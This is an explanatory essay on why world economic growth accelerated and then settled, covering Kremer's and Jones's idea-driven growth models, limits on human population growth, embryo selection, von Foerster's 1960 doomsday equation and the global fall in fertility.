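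Tasmania also doesn't fit the equation, in which technology can only improve. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. Kremer suggests adding a rate, f, at which societies forget technology. Technology then grows at cP − f, so a population smaller than f/c loses technology over time. This makes population size even more important for small groups, which may need a minimum number of people just to keep what they know. Kremer thinks forgetting matters little for the world as a whole.

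### What if ideas get harder to find?

Kremer assumed that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. Jones uses a more general equation for research:

dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1−b)

L is the number of researchers and d is their productivity. The exponent m accounts for duplicated effort, since researchers working at the same time may make the same discoveries. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas if m is 1, but raises it by only 68% if m is 0.75. The exponent b measures diminishing returns to research. If b is zero, as in Kremer's model, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving technology at the same percentage rate forever. If b is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

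Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, d × L^m / A^b. Suppose m and b are both 1, and a fixed number of researchers initially improves technology by 2% a year. Once technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it by only 1% a year, and once it has quadrupled, by 0.5%. To keep growth at 2%, the number of researchers would have to double every time technology doubles. In general, the long-run growth rate of technology is m/b times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

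So technology can't keep growing at a steady percentage unless the number of researchers keeps growing too. A single increase in their number has only a temporary effect on growth. If researchers are already increasing by 2% a year and their number suddenly doubles, technology growth jumps from 2% to 4% and then drifts back down to 2%. Technology ends up twice as advanced as it would have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) also finds that long-run growth depends on population growth in a model where research uses money as well as people. In that model, periods of fast and slow innovation can alternate if diminishing returns are strong enough.

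Jones's equation allows growth to accelerate if population responds to technology as Malthus described. If land's share in production is one third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. If m and b are both 1, the next percentage gain is twice as hard, but eight times as many people are working on it, so growth becomes four times as fast. If b is 3 instead, the next gain is eight times as hard, which exactly offsets the extra people, so growth is only exponential. In general, growth accelerates if m/b is larger than land's share.

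Modern estimates are very close to this boundary. Jones puts b at about 3 for the American economy, assuming that m is 1. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses 0.32 for m/b, slightly less than one third. This helps explain why *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if we estimate one of its main parameters from recent data.

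That would be a serious problem if land's share were one third, but Kremer calls this a generous estimate. With a share of one tenth, the same modern figures would give strong acceleration. Modern estimates of b may also be a poor guide to how farmers and craftsmen found better methods by trial and error. Kremer's own estimate of b is only 0.6, though he assumes that the historical relationship between population and growth holds to get it. So the loop could have produced hyperbolic growth even with diminishing returns, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it did.

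### Why didn't China industrialise first?

China had far more people than Britain but industrialised later, which Garfinkel counts as evidence against the idea that population drives growth. Kremer explains cases like this by arguing that ideas cross borders. He compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium has fewer people, but it has the skills and institutions to use technology from all over the world. Jones makes the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore. On this view, the model applies to the world as a whole, or to regions with no outside contact.

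This explains why small countries can be rich, but not why a small country led the world in invention. Kremer allows for that by letting people's inventiveness vary with income and institutions. A crowded country could then be poor and so invent little. But extra people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. He also argues that such differences matter less over time than between countries, because average income in a Malthusian world stays roughly constant as population grows. More people should therefore still mean more ideas.

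The reply works only if people's inventiveness changed little over the centuries. If institutions could make one Briton many times as inventive as one person in China, better institutions could also have made the whole world more inventive around 1800. Kremer himself suggests this may have happened during the Industrial Revolution. If so, population might explain part of the long acceleration but not its most dramatic episode.

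### How much did institutions contribute?

Jones (2001) tried to separate these effects by simulating the world economy from 25,000 BCE onwards. The simulation uses his research equation and a fixed supply of land. People choose how many children to have, and death rates fall as consumption rises. Jones also includes the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons, which he treats as a measure of property rights.

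He first held the share constant. With the values he chose, the simulated economy stagnated for thousands of years and then had an industrial revolution without any outside push. If diminishing returns to research and the shortage of land are too strong, however, population keeps growing but living standards never take off. Even when the revolution occurs, the simulated population grows too large along the way.

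Jones then adjusted the share paid to inventors, and sometimes the productivity of the whole economy, until the simulation matched the historical population figures exactly. In this version, the world produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the 20th century as in the first period after 25,000 BCE. That increase is the product of three factors:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
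|---|---|
| More people | 108 |
| Earlier discoveries making research easier | 4 |
| More resources going to inventors | 245 |

Before 1900, population and payments to inventors contributed about equally. When Jones removed the 20th-century rise in payments, rapid growth still began, but more than 300 years later. He concludes that, at least in his model, some industrial revolution was inevitable but its timing was not.

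Jones got the factor of 245 by fitting his simulation to population figures, not by measuring property rights. He assumed that 5% of world output went to inventors in the 20th century, then calculated the earlier shares needed to match those figures. The factor would therefore include the effect of any other cause of faster invention, such as better schools or the scientific method. Some of the results are also hard to believe, since the share is zero from 500 BCE to 600 CE and again in the 17th century.

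The English evidence makes the last of these look especially doubtful. Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600 and then about 2% per decade until 1800. England is only one country, but it became the centre of the Industrial Revolution, and its productivity began to rise in a century when Jones's simulation has no payment for invention. Growth also began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown, so explanations that start with that revolution fit the timing poorly.

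The same estimates are a problem for Kremer's smooth acceleration. With land's share at one third, the slope in his world data implies that technology should have improved by about a quarter between 1250 and 1600, but English productivity didn't improve at all. Over the next two centuries, the slope implies growth of about 1% per decade, half the English rate. English technology may have improved more slowly than the world's before 1600, but the change around that date was sharper than we would expect from the growth of world population.

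### Coal, science and culture

Other explanations start with energy. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England also had very cheap coal. This made inventing machines that used coal to save labour profitable in England, while workers in most other places were too cheap to replace. The technology spread after further inventions made it worth using elsewhere.

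Christiano objected that growth was already rising before fossil fuels mattered, and that many industries sped up without them. Garfinkel agreed about the timing. In Allen's account, coal matters mainly from the 19th century, after trade had already made England richer.

Coal also reduced the need for land, because it replaced firewood, which takes land to grow. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in English output during the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important in production, rather than to faster productivity growth. In Kremer's model, land's share would fall, so the same improvement in technology could support a larger increase in population, which would strengthen the loop. Energy could therefore have contributed even if the loop was also at work, but the rate of invention would explain less of the faster growth.

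The historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the kind of knowledge people had. The popular summary of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, which Mokyr shared, describes his distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, innovation relied mostly on knowing how. Inventors who don't know why a method works are more likely to run into dead ends. According to the magazine Inside Story, Mokyr also thinks growth needs a culture in which people share knowledge, accept that it may change and try to apply it.

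In Jones's equation, a better understanding of nature could raise d, the productivity of researchers, or lower b by slowing the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Either change would speed up technological progress without a larger population. But science probably did more to keep the Industrial Revolution going than to start it. James Hargreaves, for example, invented the spinning jenny by tinkering with existing machinery and needed no scientific theory, according to Econlib, an economics website.

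Erdil and Besiroglu think the ideas-based account explains history fairly well, but they give some weight to the view that institutions are more fundamental. They add that if this view is right, we should be less confident that a larger workforce would produce explosive growth. A large population with weak incentives to invent, or little understanding of why things work, might contribute much less than Kremer's model implies.

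Better institutions can't keep accelerating growth the way a growing number of researchers can. They can raise the share of output that goes to inventors, but that share can't exceed 100%, so it could rise at most twentyfold from Jones's figure of 5%. Institutions also matter more when there are many people to respond to them. Jones estimates that in 25,000 BCE, the world's 3.3 million people took several hundred years to produce a single new idea. Even if they had been twice as inventive, each new idea would still have taken generations.

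## What does the argument assume about human reproduction?

If ideas come from people, economic growth can keep accelerating only while population growth does too. Better technology has greatly increased the number of people the world can feed, but it has barely changed how parents make and raise a child. Pregnancy still takes nine months, as it did in 10,000 BCE. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* notes that children are born immature and need many years of care.

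A reproduction technology is the process that produces new workers. The ideas-based explanation of history makes assumptions about the cost and speed of this process, and about how it responds to income.

### Income, cost and speed

The explanation assumes that population grows when people have more to eat. Kremer cites surveys of the evidence that found this was true for most of history, when incomes were low, though the relationship has since reversed in richer societies.

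Raising a new worker mainly takes parents' time, and Jones assumes that each birth requires the same amount of it in every era. In his simulation, a population that did nothing but raise children would have a birth rate of 10% a year, about twice the highest on record, which means each birth takes ten years of one adult's time. Those ten years are worth $5,000 if an adult produces $500 worth of goods a year, and $500,000 if better technology raises that to $50,000. Technology reduces the working time needed to produce most goods, but in this model it never reduces the time needed to raise a child.

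Medicine is a partial exception. In early societies, at least half of all children died before they could have children of their own, so parents needed two or more births for each surviving adult. Now they need little more than one. A reduction this large can't happen again, because survival can't rise above 100%.

Kremer's simple model also puts no limit on how fast population can grow. His fuller model includes a maximum growth rate, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up with it even if everyone wants a large family.

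### The biological ceiling

We can estimate this maximum with a short formula:

growth rate of population ≈ ln(R) / T

R is the number of daughters per woman who survive to have children themselves, and T is the generation time, here the average age of mothers when they give birth. Each generation is R times as large as the last and arrives T years later. The table uses a generation time of 28 years.

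| Surviving daughters per woman | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | never |
| 1.25 | 0.8% | 87 years |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 3 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 4 | 5.0% | 14 years |

The second row is roughly the best that an early society could do if women had five children and half of them died young.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, each additional surviving daughter raises the growth rate by less than the one before. Doubling the growth rate requires squaring R, so growth of 2.5% a year takes two surviving daughters per woman, 5% takes four, and about 10% takes sixteen. For population to grow by 30% a year, each woman would need about 1,550 surviving daughters, because the population would have to multiply by 1.3^28 in a generation.

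A shorter generation time would raise growth more. With three surviving daughters and a generation time of 20 years, growth would be 5.5% a year. But women can't have large families and have all their children young, because the births are spread over about two decades. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* puts the natural maximum for human population growth between 1% and 10% a year. The biological reasons it lists include long pregnancies, childhoods and periods of breastfeeding, and an end to childbearing between the ages of 35 and 50.

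### The fastest-growing populations on record

The Hutterites, a religious community in North America who opposed birth control and shared their property, came close to the maximum. Their married women had around ten children each until the generation born in the early 1900s, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*. Time magazine reported a birth rate of 45.9 per 1,000 when there were about 8,000 Hutterites. At that rate, their numbers would have grown by less than 4.6% a year even if nobody had died.

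Their actual growth was slower. About 400 Hutterites lived in the United States in 1880. *Protocol*, the plan for a study of influenza in their colonies, puts the number in Canada in the 2000s at 30,665. About three quarters of the colonies are in Canada, so if colonies are the same size in both countries, the total was about 41,000. That means the population grew roughly 3.6% a year and doubled every 19 years, which corresponds to slightly fewer than three surviving daughters per woman. Ten children would mean about five daughters, but some died, left or never married. Families have also become smaller, as Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports.

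The Amish, another religious group with large families, have grown at almost the same pace. Holmes reports in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* that their numbers in the United States rose from 5,000 in 1900 to 404,575, doubling about every 20 years. Both groups had modern medicine and could trade with a rich country around them, so the whole world would find it hard to grow much faster. A ceiling of 3.9% therefore looks realistic, and perhaps a little high.

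For most of history, population growth was far below this. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, grew by 1.38% a year in the data cited by *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*. At that rate, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE would have become 8 billion in about 550 years. Population instead grew by a small fraction of 1% a year for thousands of years, so death and hunger must have limited it far more than the speed of reproduction did. This is why Kremer could leave out the ceiling and still fit the early data.

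### When would the ceiling have mattered?

On Kremer's fitted line, population growth reaches 3.9% at about 7.4 billion people. If population follows this line from 2.5 billion in 1950, it passes 7.4 billion in 2000 and goes to infinity in 2026, the same year as in von Foerster's calculation. The table repeats this calculation for other ceilings.

| Highest possible population growth | Population when growth reaches it | Year |
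|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (two surviving daughters) | 4.8 billion | 1986 |
| 3.9% (three surviving daughters) | 7.4 billion | 2000 |
| 4.6% (Hutterite birth rate, no deaths) | 8.8 billion | 2004 |
| 10% (top of the published range) | 19 billion | 2016 |

So human population could never have followed the hyperbola to its end, even if families had stayed large. The exact ceiling makes little difference, because the growth rate on a hyperbola climbs steeply in its last few decades. With a ceiling of 3.9%, population would have grown exponentially after 2000 and reached about 20 billion by 2026. Actual population growth peaked decades before 2000, at little more than half this ceiling.

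How the ceiling affects output depends on whether ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's simple model they don't, so technology would still improve faster as population grew, and its growth rate would double every 18 years. If land's share of production is one third, growth of gross world product (GWP) would pass 30% a year in the 2070s, compared with about 2022 without the ceiling. With the ceiling, growth would still be super-exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

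With diminishing returns to research, the acceleration would stop. If b is about 3, as modern American data suggest, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. Population growth of 3.9% would then produce technology growth of 1.3%. Even if land placed no limit on production, GWP would grow at a steady rate of about 5%, which is faster than today but far below 30%.

### Larger families and artificial wombs

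Higher birth rates would increase the number of workers without changing how they are produced. Suppose couples everywhere went from having two surviving children to four. Population growth would rise from zero to 2.5% a year, and technology growth would eventually rise by about 0.8 percentage points if b is 3. For growth to keep accelerating after this one-time increase, each generation would need larger families than the last, and the required size would soon become impossible.

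Extra children would also take up their parents' time before contributing anything themselves. At Jones's figure of ten years per birth, two extra children would take up 20 of the roughly 90 years that their parents work between them. The children could not start contributing for about 20 years, or longer if they were going to do research. Hutterite children generally leave school at 15, according to *Protocol*, but someone who goes on to advance modern science may still be studying at 28. Better technology has probably lengthened this delay, since there is more to learn before reaching the frontier.

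Artificial wombs, which would carry a pregnancy outside the body, could remove the biological limit on the number of births. They would also save mothers some time and physical strain. But pregnancy takes nine months and raising a child takes about twenty years, so even an instant pregnancy would shorten the time from conception to adulthood by less than 4%.

The need to raise children would then limit growth. Suppose artificial wombs could produce any number of babies and nobody ever died. Today's adults would be the entire population of 20 years ago, which was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^20, where g is the annual population growth rate. At 3.9% growth, there would be slightly more than one person under 20 for each adult. At 10% there would be nearly six, and at 30% there would be 189.

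One adult would have to feed, care for and teach those 189 children while also producing everything else. Machines could reduce the parental time each child takes, and enough help might make such a large generation possible. But machines that could raise 189 children for every adult could probably do most other jobs too, so it would make more sense to use them for those jobs than to wait 20 years for the children to grow up.

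### Longer working lives

If people worked from age 20 to 110 instead of 20 to 65, the same number of births would support twice as many workers. The cost of raising each person would also be spread over twice as many years of work. But the workforce would take 45 years to double, growing by about 1.5% a year on average, and would then stop growing unless birth rates changed.

Ending death wouldn't restore the acceleration either. If each couple had two children and nobody died, every generation would add the same number of people. Population would grow linearly, so its percentage growth rate would keep falling. Jones's simulation assumes that death rates fall to zero as people become very rich, but population growth still ends because birth rates also fall to zero.

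Longer lives might help research in other ways, for example by giving scientists more time to use what they have learned, but they wouldn't make the next generation arrive sooner. If people put off having children because they had more time, the generation time would get longer and population growth would slow.

### Embryo selection

Embryo selection could change people's abilities without changing the number of people. During in vitro fertilisation, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A company can then read each embryo's DNA and use many small genetic differences to predict traits such as intelligence, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that this would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the following 50 years. They expected much larger effects if scientists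 could also make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Companies now sell this service. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF. The company estimates an average gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents would otherwise get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain is about half that, or 7.2 points, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains. An outside analysis cited by Komando estimates a gain closer to 5 points. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates an upper limit of about 6 points for the best predictor of this general kind.

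All these figures come from statistical models. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings in a British health database, where its model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores. Nobody has checked the gains by following children born after this kind of selection. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus's evidence didn't show the company could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an opinion from the American society of fertility doctors, says nobody should use such tests to select for nonmedical traits. For disease risks, ASRM would allow them only in research.

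Choosing from more embryos brings diminishing gains. In a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51 and the best of a thousand 3.24. On Nucleus's figures, those would be gains of about 7, 12 and 15 points. Most patients have far fewer embryos to choose from. The essay *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the typical number at around five and notes that the best embryo often fails to implant. Its analysis of 2016 technology found that choosing the best of ten would gain about 3 points before losses, but less than 1 point after allowing for the losses in real IVF patients.

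About 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents used selection and each baby gained the full 7.2 points, the average for all newborns would rise by only 0.14 points.

The effect could be much larger if everyone used it, particularly if a small number of exceptional people produce most new ideas. Raising the average IQ by 7.2 points would roughly quadruple the number of people above 145. If these people did all the research, and b is 3, technology would eventually be about 60% more advanced than otherwise. That would be very valuable, but it would be a single gain spread over many decades, after which growth would return to its earlier rate. To keep growth higher, parents would have to make each generation more able than the last. Even if each generation were twice as inventive as its parents, and a generation lasted 28 years, the effect on research would match that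 of 2.5% annual growth in the number of researchers.

Iterated embryo selection could make much larger changes. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, use these to create new embryos, select among them and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up, and perhaps raise traits by several standard deviations. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds might take only a year, but describes the technology as distant because it depends on many laboratory breakthroughs.

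This would greatly shorten the generation time for selection, but not the time it takes to raise a worker. After a dozen rounds of selection in the laboratory, someone would still have to give birth to the child and raise it. If the first such children were born in 2040, they would turn 20 in 2060.

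## Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?

The curve that sent world population to infinity in November 2026 came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that halving the years left roughly doubles the population, which is nearly the r = 2 case from the first section. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by only about 7%.

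The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and that the published error range was 5.5 years either side. The prediction therefore doesn't expire until May 2032. But even if we move the date to 2032 and leave the other numbers alone, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. The real figure is around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

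| Year | Formula | Recorded population | Formula's yearly growth since the row above | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. Both are right about the totals, but growth rates show that the acceleration ended about twenty years earlier. The formula's growth rate passes 2% a year in 1977, and actual population growth has never been that fast since. Population was already above the prediction in 1960 and grew unusually quickly for the next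 decade, so the prediction didn't catch up until the 1990s.

### What the formula left out

Von Foerster and colleagues expected a larger population to grow faster because humans can communicate and cooperate. Most animals compete with each other for food and space, so crowding slows their growth and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve. Humans, they argued, can act together as what game theory calls a single player against nature, and that player gets stronger as the population grows. This feedback is close to the one in Kremer's model, but it doesn't involve any economics.

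They were confident partly because the formula did well on past data. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own prediction seemed safer still because it reached only 4% further in time than their data, but that percentage understates how far they were extrapolating. On their curve, population doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the next 68 years.

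The hyperbolic pattern may also have held for less than three centuries before it broke down, rather than for two thousand years. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko retested the formula on data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population growth was slow and exponential at first, then gradually sped up, and only from around 1700 followed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030.

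The 1960 paper correctly predicted that technology would keep feeding everyone, with the joke that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. To prevent this, it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level. It estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The paper described the mechanism as extraordinarily hard to set up, and mentioned laws and taxes on larger families as methods.

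Shendruk reports that the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. It fell that far mostly without the taxes. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for never allowing for people choosing to have fewer children, which seems fair, although the paper did discuss smaller families as a policy goal.

The economist Javier Birchenall returned to von Foerster's 1960 prediction in *Science* in 2026. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) says that Birchenall covers the formula's successes and eventual failure but misses its irony. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show that projecting a fixed model forward is hopeless when the system can regulate itself. The 1960 paper supports part of this. Von Foerster and his coauthors clearly didn't expect infinitely many people, but they described the regulator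 as something governments would have to build.

### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as countries grew richer. Death rates fall before birth rates do. Malthus was writing just as Britain entered the phase between the two declines, and ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that he mistook the pattern of that phase for a general law.

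Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2% a year. Better medicine and sanitation then reduce deaths to 15. If births stay at 40, population growth rises to 2.5%. Once births also fall to 15, the population stops growing.

Much of the world was in the middle of this process in the decades after 1950, when both population and GWP grew faster than ever before. The steepest part of the historical acceleration was therefore due in large part to a fall in death rates that could happen only once. This is consistent with the ideas-based explanation, since medicine is a product of accumulated knowledge. But it means that population growth would eventually have slowed somewhat however many children parents chose to have.

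Parents decided to have far fewer children. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the global average has fallen from over 5 children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3. In Africa it was almost 7 in the 1970s and is now almost 4.

Hannusch and Yum (2026) list falling mortality among the causes of fertility decline in their review of fertility theories. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to raise the same number of adults. This alone would reduce births but not the number of survivors. Population growth falls only if parents also want smaller families or become better at avoiding births they don't want.

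Extra income helps families near subsistence have more children, because their main obstacle is food. For richer families the main obstacle is time, and higher wages are one reason to want fewer children. A child takes as much of its parents' time as ever, so better-paid parents give up more income to care for it. This effect became stronger as women, who did most of the childcare, gained access to better-paid work.

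### Galor and Weil's theory

In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a theory in which technical progress first enlarges families and later shrinks them. Parents divide their time between earning a living and raising children, and they care about both how many children they have and how skilled those children become. Children can learn all they need by copying their parents when technology changes slowly, but faster change makes old skills out of date and schooling worthwhile, because it helps people adapt. Parents then have fewer children and put more time into each one.

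To illustrate both effects, suppose parents are willing to spend up to 20% of their time on children but must first earn enough to live on. A child takes 10% of a parent's time without schooling, and more with it.

| Stage | Time needed to earn a bare living | Time spent on children | Time per child | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, slow progress | 90% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Richer, slow progress | 60% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
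| Richer still, fast progress | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Even faster progress | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |

One child per parent keeps the population constant if every child survives. With parents' preferences unchanged, better technology leads to more people between the first and second rows, as Malthus described, but to fewer and better-educated people between the second and third.

In this theory, the feedback between people and ideas ends the population boom. A growing population speeds up technical progress until schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated children then speed up progress further, which makes schooling even more valuable. This feedback between schooling and progress can replace the one between population and progress only for a while, because the years a person can spend in school are limited.

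Some evidence fits the theory. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and his coauthors used an economic model and found a strong relationship between falling fertility and rising education, according to The Penn Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming*. But his more recent paper with Patrick Norrick makes the theory look incomplete. They split fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a part that all countries share and a separate trend for each country, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The shared part peaked in 1978. Of the separate trends, 219 are falling and none has levelled off.

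The recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. If the rewards of schooling in a fast-changing economy explained it, we would more naturally expect the steepest falls among the educated. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

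### How contraception weakened the loop

Artificial wombs and embryo selection, covered in the last section, would make it easier to produce people or change their abilities. Contraception is also a reproductive technology, but it makes it easier to avoid having children. It changes how births respond to income without changing the cost or length of childhood.

In Kremer's model, population automatically follows the food supply. But with reliable contraception, a richer society has more people only if parents want more children. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. The pill was a product of the accumulating knowledge that had sped up population growth, and it helped to slow that growth.

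Modern contraception is only part of the reason fertility fell. French families began to shrink before 1800, when the available methods were late marriage, abstinence and withdrawal. Schooling and the income parents give up to care for children help explain why people wanted fewer of them, and modern methods then made it much easier to have fewer. Tyler Cowen, commenting on the fertility paper at Marginal Revolution, says the 1978 peak makes him think of birth control with a delay, because it is often much harder to get in practice than simple accounts suggest. Slow improvements in access could explain some of the later falls in poor countries, though he offers this as a reaction, not a tested result.

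### Why incomes kept growing at 2%

If population growth drives ideas, the fall in fertility should eventually have slowed the growth of income per person. That growth hasn't slowed much in the leading economies, and American income per person still grows at close to the 2% a year it has averaged since around 1870.

The growth rate of technology equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage improvement each researcher produces. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured both and found that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but growth had not sped up. Le Van and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that, across many industries, a given rate of progress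 has required rapidly increasing effort.

The size of the fall depends on what counts as progress. Chip density, for instance, leaves out improvements in power use and reliability, even though some of the researchers counted were working on those. But such errors would have to be enormous to offset a twentyfold increase in effort.

In a more recent model by Le Van and colleagues, accumulated knowledge makes the next discovery harder for a research team with a given budget, but it also makes the economy richer, which pays for a larger budget. The larger budget can offset some or all of the added difficulty, though long-run growth in the model still depends on population.

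Where did all the extra researchers come from, if not from larger families? Jones's accounting for the United States since the 1950s gives an answer. Of the 2% annual growth, 1.7 percentage points came from changes that can't go on indefinitely, as For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* notes. His breakdown is:

| Source of growth in American income per person | Percentage points a year |
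|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Talented people moving into jobs that suit them | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Only the last row can continue indefinitely, and only while population grows. With b, the measure of diminishing returns to research, at about 3, that row corresponds to population growth of about 1% a year. The first row corresponds to a research share that grows by about 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, and that growth has to stop by the time the share reaches 100%.

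Higher output still led to more ideas in the 20th century, because richer societies paid for more schooling and moved more people into laboratories. But the number of researchers grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, and each further gain took more work, so economic growth was steady instead of accelerating.

### Growth with a shrinking population

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN's 2019 central projection had no peak before 2100.

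Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world population will peak much sooner. They estimate that fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps population constant. This is about 2.2 worldwide, because some children die. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). In recent data, 37 countries had 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. Population will still rise for a while, because the large generations born when families were bigger are now having children (Economics Observatory, *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*).

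Fertility could recover, but there is little historical evidence that it will. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen to a low level, it has not rebounded. Payments to parents can have a large effect on births in a given year without much changing the lifetime total.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that in the standard models of idea-driven growth, a permanent decline in population causes living standards to stop rising while the population gradually disappears. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to what today's number of researchers would do in 100 years, and that finite amount of research produces a finite amount of progress.

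The table applies this to the earlier research equation, assuming that technology initially grows at 2% a year, b is 3, no effort is duplicated and the share of people in research stays constant. It shows the level of technology as a multiple of today's.

| Population growth per year | After 100 years | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 4.9 | no limit |
| 0% | 1.9 | 2.7 | no limit |
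| −1% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If women had about 1.5 children each, the population would shrink by 1% a year, and women in several rich countries now have fewer than that. Technology would then level off at less than twice its present level, or at 7.4 times its present level if ideas did not get harder to find. Over the first century, though, a shrinking population would make only a modest difference compared with a constant one, so the stagnation would take a long time to become obvious.

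In Jones's model, a society that raises its birth rate soon enough can return to lasting growth, but one that waits too long can get stuck in decline even if it then follows the best possible policy.

Evidence from individual countries looks more encouraging. A 2026 study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. MIT's summary of the study stresses that technology and investment can respond to an ageing workforce. For example, firms short of workers have more reason to buy robots. Straus discusses the study with Scott in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*.

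The study is a weak test of Jones's argument because it covers the past 70 years, when world population was growing and any country with few children could use ideas from elsewhere. Jones describes a world in which the total number of researchers falls, and no modern data exist for that.

### Is steady growth simply normal?

Some economists would doubt that any acceleration was interrupted. In Solow's 1956 model, technology improves at a constant percentage rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth. If modern economies work this way, the Industrial Revolution moved the leading countries from near-stagnation to a normal growth rate of about 2% a year, and only that move needs explaining. This fits Garfinkel's view that history contains a single transition.

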